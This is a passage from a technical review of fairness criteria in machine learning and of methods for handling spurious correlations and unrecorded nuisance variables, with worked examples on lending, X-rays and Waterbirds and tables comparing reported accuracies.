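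The remedy also assumes that group membership affects the recording of crime but not crime itself. If true rates differ, demographic parity reintroduces the errors described above. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether true rates differ, so someone has to investigate how the labels were produced. Hardt and colleagues likewise advise that people who know the field scrutinize the target variable.

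### Fairness for one label does not carry over to another

Fair representations are appealing partly because one organization could remove the protected information and then share the data freely. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the hope that other parties could use such data "without any risk of disparate outcomes". Separation can't guarantee this because it is defined for a particular label.

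Let r(X) be the bank's decision, which satisfies separation with respect to repayment, and suppose an employer uses it to predict job performance. Suppose also that half of each group would perform well and that performance is unrelated to repayment within each group. Then r(X) is positive for 45% of the good performers in group A and 24% of those in group B, so an employer who treats a positive decision as a sign of reliability would favour group A.

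If the other uses are known in advance, one can add a penalty for each label. If they are unknown, only marginal independence offers a guarantee, because every classifier built on a representation with this property satisfies demographic parity. But marginal independence also imposes a lower bound on errors whenever base rates differ. Chouldechova and Roth add that the benefit depends critically on how completely the method removes the association with the protected attribute, which makes it hard for a regulator to certify the data as fair.

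### Equality by making people worse off

A bank can satisfy equalized odds by refusing everyone, and the lending example shows that it may have a financial reason to do so. If the bank breaks even when 82% of its loans are good, each default costs as much as 4.6 good loans earn. Its 450 loans to group A then make a net profit equal to the earnings of 172 good loans, while its 240 loans to group B lose as much as 204 good loans earn. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to group A. Under equalized odds, its most profitable policy with the same information is to lend to nobody, so the 400 good applicants in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one.

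Hardt and colleagues reply that the rule changes the bank's incentives. If better data halved the false-positive rate to 5% in both groups, the bank's profit without a fairness rule would rise by the equivalent of 114 good loans, and it would still lend only to group A. Under equalized odds, its profit would rise from zero to the equivalent of 264 good loans, and it would lend to both groups. The rule therefore gives the bank a stronger incentive to improve its predictions, but this helps only if the bank can do so at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, the rule may simply reduce lending.

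Training with a penalty can cause a similar problem by accident. In the CelebA experiment, for example, the model missed most blond people of both sexes.

### Methods for equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues correct a finished model instead of retraining it. For each group, they choose two thresholds on the score, approve everyone above the higher one, refuse everyone below the lower one and decide at random in between. If the original score is close to the best possible, the corrected decisions are close to the best that satisfy equalized odds. The method requires each person's group when the decision is made, and this information may be unavailable. Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, concluded that correction after training is not sufficient and that equalized odds has to be part of the learning.

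Zhao and colleagues do this with two adversaries, one for each label. They also replace the usual loss with one that gives the false-positive and false-negative rates equal importance. Their reason is that equalized odds does not imply equal overall error rates. When it holds, the difference between the groups' error rates is

|difference in base rates| × |false-positive rate − false-negative rate|

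which in the lending example is 0.3 × |0.1 − 0.2|, or 3 percentage points. Making the two kinds of error equally common removes the difference. They also prove that a classifier satisfying equalized odds never has a larger gap in approval rates than a perfect classifier would. In the example, the gap is 21 points, compared with 30 for a perfect classifier.

On the census data, the other methods tested left a gap of about 12 points between the error rates of men and women, while the balanced-loss method nearly eliminated the gap at the strongest penalty. But it also made noticeably more errors in total, because only a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes and the balanced loss gives them extra weight. On the COMPAS data, where the labels are more evenly split, it lost the least accuracy of the fair methods. A version with the usual label loss also achieved a small equalized-odds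 gap on the census data, so the extra errors came from equalizing overall error rates, not from equalized odds.

Anthis and Veitch's predictor needs no adversary. They train an ordinary model on the input and the group, and then average its predictions over both possible groups:

f(x) = p(z = 1) f(x, 1) + p(z = 0) f(x, 0)

This doesn't require knowing a person's group when the model is used. If the correlation is purely spurious, the model is counterfactually fair and satisfies whichever group criterion matches the source of the bias.

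### Methods for sufficiency

Liu and colleagues' result might suggest that sufficiency needs no special method. Shui, Xu and colleagues object that it may fail for large networks with few examples per group. They prove that the sufficiency gap is at most four times the average distance between the model's predictions and those of the best predictor for each person's group. Their method therefore alternates between two steps:

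1. Train a separate model for each group, with a penalty for moving away from a shared model.
2. Move the shared model closer to all the group models.

The penalty stops a small group's model from overfitting. The bound on the average error of the group models tightens as the number of groups grows, even when each group is small. On two text datasets, the shared model had smaller sufficiency gaps than the alternatives and almost the same accuracy. The approach helps little if the best predictors for different groups are very different, because no shared model can be close to all of them.

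*Fair Representation Learning through Implicit Path Alignment* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the constraint of invariant risk minimization, with groups in place of environments.

*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) compares that representation method with a reweighting method designed for sufficiency. On a dataset of toxic comments, ordinary training had a sufficiency gap of 0.173, which supports the objection to relying on ordinary training. The representation method reduced the gap to 0.091 but lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 74.5%. Reweighting for sufficiency reduced the gap to 0.028, with an accuracy of 76.3%. The choice of weights matters, because a reweighting method that aims only to preserve accuracy while improving fairness had a gap of 0.190. Simple changes to the data also often did better than a constraint on the representation in the results for robustness.

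### Recent doubts and guarantees

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), a review of the field, advises that better-understood methods, such as fair reductions, may be preferable for now. Fair reductions turn a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems with different weights.

*Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) combines a sufficiency objective with a fairness objective. Sufficiency here means that the representation keeps all the information about the label, and the fairness condition is marginal independence. Despite its name, the method does not aim for predictive parity.

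A model can also satisfy a criterion on its training data and violate it on new people. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives bounds on how unfair a classifier can be on new data, for any measure that is a difference between two groups' risks. Such bounds assume the new people come from the same distribution as the training data. They therefore complement the results on risk invariance, which allow the distribution to change but do not account for errors from a limited sample.

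## When the nuisance is unrecorded or only partly known

Almost every method so far needs the nuisance recorded for each training example, but sometimes nobody has recorded it or even suspects that it matters. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove that inputs and labels alone are then not enough. For any learning algorithm, there is a nuisance-varying family on which the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from one member, does no better than guessing on another, even though p⊥(y | x) is right 90% of the time on every member.

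The proof uses two families of distributions that share a member. Suppose X-rays show a pale patch and a corner mark, and each agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of the training data, independently of the other given the diagnosis. A classifier should rely on the patch if the mark is a hospital's stamp, but on the mark if the patch is a scanner fault and the mark is a symptom. The training data look identical in both cases, and no classifier beats 50% on every member of both families. A method that works without records of the nuisance must therefore use some other knowledge.

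### Part of the image as a stand-in

When the nuisance leaves a visible trace in the input, that trace can be used in its place. NuRD used the border of each X-ray, which lies outside the lungs and so reflects the scanner but not the pneumonia. However, a scanner alters the whole image, not just the border. Puli and colleagues also point out that departments within one hospital may use different scanners, a difference their two datasets do not record.

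Let S be the stand-in and Z the real nuisance. The guarantees carry over to S only on members where p(x | y, s) stays fixed. This distribution is

p(x | y, s) = Σ_z p(x | y, s, z) p(z | y, s)

and its last factor changes with the link between scanner and diagnosis, unless the border reveals the scanner exactly.

Suppose there are two scanners, the scanner matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the border indicates the right scanner 90% of the time. The border then matches the diagnosis in 82% of cases. Weights based on the border make the border independent of the diagnosis, but the scanner still matches the diagnosis in 74% of the weighted data. A network that sees the rest of the image can exploit this remaining correlation.

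A separation penalty can do better than the weights. If the representation does not pick up the border's own errors, then

p(r | y, s) = Σ_z p(r | y, z) p(z | y, s)

With two scanners, this is the same for both values of s only if p(r | y, z) is the same for both scanners. Exact separation from the border therefore implies exact separation from the scanner. In practice the penalty is never exactly zero, and in this example any remaining dependence on the scanner looks only half as large when measured through the border. If there are more kinds of scanner than the border can distinguish, a representation can be separated from the border and still depend on the scanner.

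### Corrupted inputs as stand-ins

Choosing the border requires knowing where the nuisance is visible and the label's real signal is not. *Nuisances via Negativa* relies on knowledge of the signal instead. Puli and colleagues corrupt each input to destroy the signal, then train a network to predict the label from what is left. If the network does better than chance, it must be using the nuisance. For pictures of birds, they cut each picture into small squares and shuffle them, which destroys the bird's shape but keeps much of the background's colour and texture. The corrupted input T(x) then replaces the nuisance in NuRD's weights, which become p(y)/p(y | T(x)).

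This works perfectly in one of the paper's toy examples. The label is 1, 2 or 3, the nuisance z is a number, and the input is three copies of z with the sign reversed in the position given by the label. Shuffling the three numbers hides the label, but z can still be recovered as their sum.

In general, let p_T be the distribution that these weights produce. Puli and colleagues prove that

‖p⊥ − p_T‖₁ ≤ mε

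where the left-hand side is the total absolute difference between the two distributions over inputs and labels, which is at most 2. The number ε is the root-mean-square difference between p(y | T(x)) and p(y | z), and m is a limit on the root-mean-square size of 1/p(y | T(x)). If two equally common labels match the nuisance 90% of the time, m is about 7. An ε of 0.05 then gives a bound of 0.36, so a classifier's accuracy on the two distributions can differ by at most 18 percentage points. If they match 99% of the time, m is about 71 and the bound is useless. Nobody can estimate ε without recorded nuisances, so in practice the bound explains what a good corruption must do but does not certify one.

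Their experiments train on data with a 90% correlation and test on data where it is reversed. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on Waterbirds and on detecting an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections.

| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Recorded nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled squares | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Centre masked out | 86.9% | 78.7% |
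| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Random noise added | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% |

On the bird images, three corruptions did about as well as using the recorded backgrounds. These runs used the weights without NuRD's penalty, which helps fill a gap in the original NuRD experiments. The weights alone gained about 19 points over ERM. Even random noise, which isn't designed to hide a bird's shape, gave most of that gain, so this dataset is probably an easy test. On the X-rays, using the recorded hospital worked better than any corruption, and random cropping did worse than ERM.

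Cropping may have failed because a crop can leave the heart intact. The network then predicts the label from the heart, and the weights are larger for patients whose hearts do not look like their diagnosis. The opposite failure occurs when the corruption destroys the nuisance too, which makes the weights nearly equal and the result close to ERM. For example, shuffling would destroy the nuisance if it were a dog that often appears next to cows.

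Puli and colleagues chose the strength of each corruption using validation data weighted to make the label and nuisance independent. The procedure therefore doesn't need recorded nuisances for training, but it apparently still needs them for tuning.

### Inferring groups from mistakes and clusters

If nobody knows what the nuisance is, a network trained with ERM may reveal it. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, works in three steps:

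1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network, multiplying the loss on those examples by a constant.

If the first network relies on the background, it mostly misclassifies birds on the wrong background. But it also misclassifies unusual birds, and giving those birds more weight distorts the relation between a bird's appearance and its label. When Puli and colleagues trained the first network on images cut into squares and shuffled, so that it could not use the bird's shape, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 86.5% to 89.0%.

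The list of exceptions does not have to be exact. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples by how the trained network responds to perturbed inputs. It flags about twice as many examples as the rare groups contain, yet retraining with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Giving an ordinary example extra weight does little harm, but an exception that is missed gets no extra weight. The evidence is thin because it comes from one run on one dataset.

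Li, Liu and colleagues use clusters instead of mistakes. Their method, in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and compute the average representation for each label, called its centre.
2. Mark an example as an exception if its representation is closer to another label's centre than to its own.
3. For each label, average the exceptions and the ordinary examples separately, then take the midpoint. This estimates where the centre would be in balanced data.
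4. Learn a scale and a shift for each coordinate of the representation, the same for all labels, that move examples towards the new centre of their label.
5. Train a new last layer on the transformed representations, drawing equally from exceptions and ordinary examples.

The fourth step resembles a separation penalty, because it pulls waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water towards the same point.

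Li and colleagues prove that the second step finds the exceptions in a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1, and the input consists of y itself, a nuisance coordinate Ba and noise. The nuisance a equals y with probability ρ, and B is its strength. An exception is closer to the wrong centre when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

If a matches the label 95% of the time, the method finds exceptions for any B above 1.05. At 60%, B must exceed 2.24, and with a smaller B the method finds none. The model also assumes that the core feature always matches the label. If it sometimes didn't, some examples would be close to the wrong centre for reasons unrelated to the nuisance.

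### Whether these methods do without group labels

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Li and colleagues report and adds the results of Ye and colleagues. Where the two papers disagree about last-layer retraining, the table gives both figures, with Li and colleagues' first.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
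| ERM | none | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| JTT | validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Li and colleagues | none | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | none | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% or 70.8% | 70.1% or 81.8% |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, methods without group labels now perform almost as well as methods with them, but on CelebA they trail by four or five points. On toxic comments, the new methods are either about ten points better than last-layer retraining or one or two points worse, depending on whose baseline is used. On CheXpert, Li and colleagues' method reached 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO.

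JTT needs validation data with group labels to tune its number of training passes and its constant, although Li and colleagues list it among the methods that need no group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) places JTT among the methods supervised by group labels in the validation data, and *SAGE* (2026) adds that such methods select models on manually balanced validation sets.

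The newer methods don't use group labels but may still benefit from balanced validation data. Both Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues fit part of the model on validation data, and in the Waterbirds validation set the type of bird is independent of the background. Ye and colleagues choose among models by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels. Suppose a model recognizes 97% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land. Its accuracy on waterbirds is 79% in a balanced validation set but 95% in one distributed like the training set, where the high score hides the failures on land. A hospital with only its own correlated records would have the second kind of validation set.

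Ye and colleagues describe their method as giving more weight to misclassified examples, but their formula never gives them more weight than correctly classified ones. A correctly classified example has weight 1, and a misclassified one has weight K/(K + e), where K is the number of classes and e ≥ 0 is the network's total evidence for all of them. Uncertain mistakes therefore get more weight than confident ones. The gains may come more from balanced classes and the validation data than from this weighting.

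Even with group labels in the validation data, tuning is unreliable if the rare groups are tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that when a group has two validation examples, a long search may select a model that gets both right by chance. If 20 independent models each had a 50% chance of getting each example right, at least one would almost certainly get both right.

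### Several nuisances and missing combinations

If the data record the background Z₁ but not the light Z₂, the formula for stand-ins applies with Z₁ in place of S. The guarantees hold on members where p(z₂ | y, z₁) is the same as in training, and may fail elsewhere, as they did for the digits with a green cross.

When two nuisances are recorded, a penalty applied to each separately can miss dependence on the pair. For example, if Z₁ and Z₂ are independent fair coin tosses, a representation that encodes only whether they agree is independent of each but not of the pair. The penalty therefore has to treat every combination of values as a separate value of the nuisance, which makes empty groups more likely.

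If the training data contain no cows on snow, weighting cannot remove the correlation between background and label. In the weighted data, cows and penguins are equally common on grass, but every animal on snow is a penguin, so snow still predicts the label. The training data no longer determine p⊥, so the results about uncorrelating representations do not apply.

Part of separation's guarantee still holds. If r(X) satisfies separation on the combinations that do occur, the expected loss is constant over all members that also lack cows on snow. For other members, only the loss on cows on snow is unknown. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% in each of the three observed groups, half the animals are cows, and a fifth of the cows in deployment stand on snow. Its overall error rate is then between 9% and 19%.

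Park and colleagues analyse ERM in the extreme case where each label occurs with only one colour. In their Gaussian model, the unseen combinations are usually the worst groups. In the earlier case, where the last layer's reliance is s = 1 on colour and c = 3 on the core feature, the error is 16% on the unseen combinations and 2% on the seen ones. Held-out data contain only the seen combinations.

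In earlier experiments, the methods that still did well without overlap, such as pasting birds onto new backgrounds, relied on outside information or further assumptions.

### Whether the invariant part is always learnable

Data from several sources, or environments, can take the place of recorded nuisances, as in IRM, provided that the spurious link differs between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, under an unproved assumption, some problems have no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for finding the invariant part of the input, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In these problems, a moderate amount of data is enough for an exhaustive search to find the invariant part, but the search takes exponential time.

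Zhou and colleagues assume there is a prediction problem in which the label depends on a hidden weighted sum of a few of the many input coordinates. A moderate sample is enough to score any candidate sum, but they assume no fast algorithm can find the right one. This resembles planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden set of mutually connected points in a random network, which many computer scientists believe is hard. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from the hardness of planted clique.

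The construction takes inputs U and labels Y from the hard problem in each environment and appends one coordinate,

W = μₑY + noise

where μₑ differs between environments. Two environments are enough. Any fast algorithm that found the invariant direction would also find the hidden sum, which contradicts the assumption.

But the spurious feature W is easy to remove, because its covariance with the label changes between environments and a simple check exposes it. Dropping W leaves U, which has the same joint distribution with the label in every environment, so U satisfies both separation and sufficiency with the environment as the nuisance. The hard part is finding the predictive direction within U, and it would be just as hard without W. The theorem shows that a compact invariant predictor can be infeasible to find, not that the independence conditions are hard to enforce. It is also a worst-case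 result, and Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make fast recovery possible.

Their results on the diversity of environments are more useful in practice. Let γ measure how much the spurious features differ between environments. In their linear model, if these features have the same relation to the label in every environment, the invariant part cannot be identified, however much data there is. Otherwise, under further conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the number needed. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant coordinates found from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as much data increased the share from 70% to 100%.

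The evidence from photographs is weaker. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 86% when a strong correlation common to all environments was removed. But removing that correlation makes the task easier for any method, and ERM also improved, from 68% to 84%.

### Artificial environments from one distribution

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, try to manage with a single source and no recorded nuisance. Their labels are numbers, and they assume that

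Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ uses only causes of the label and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The input may also contain effects of the label, which predict it well until something changes.

The noise has the same average size whatever g₀ predicts. Keeping only the cases with low predictions, or weighting cases in any other way according to the prediction, therefore leaves the mean squared error of g₀ unchanged. Each such weighting is an artificial environment. For a candidate predictor g, Yang and colleagues compare its squared error R among the cases with predictions up to a threshold t with its average squared error R̄ over all cases:

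E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ t}] − R̄ · P(g(X) ≤ t)

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The training loss includes an added term, the square of this difference averaged over thresholds, with a weight λ.

In one simulation, the input contained a cause and an effect of the label. ERM used both and had a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like the training set. When the effect's relation to the label changed, ERM's error rose to between 8.9 and 13.9. With a very large λ, the error was about 4.0 in every case, the same as for g₀. With a neural network on a nonlinear problem, the error under the largest shift fell from 5.01 with ERM to 2.30 at the best λ, still well above the error of about 1 that g₀ would have had. The theory gives the rate at which λ should grow with the sample size, but not which value to use.

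The artificial environments do not include the shifts found in a nuisance-varying family. Their weights depend only on the input, so p(y | x) is the same in all of them, whereas a new relationship between label and nuisance changes p(y | x). Protection against such a change depends on finding g₀. To find it, Yang and colleagues assume that no other predictor whose errors are equally large at every predicted value is correlated with the noise. This assumption cannot be tested with data from one distribution.

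The assumption fails when ERM differs from g₀ and all the variables are jointly Gaussian, because ERM's errors are then independent of the input. The penalty on ERM is therefore zero, and the method returns the ERM predictor unchanged. In the earlier Gaussian example with entangled features, that predictor's error reaches 4.25 at a = −5. The assumed form of Y also excludes anticausal tasks such as detecting pneumonia from an X-ray, where g₀ doesn't exist because no part of the image causes the disease.
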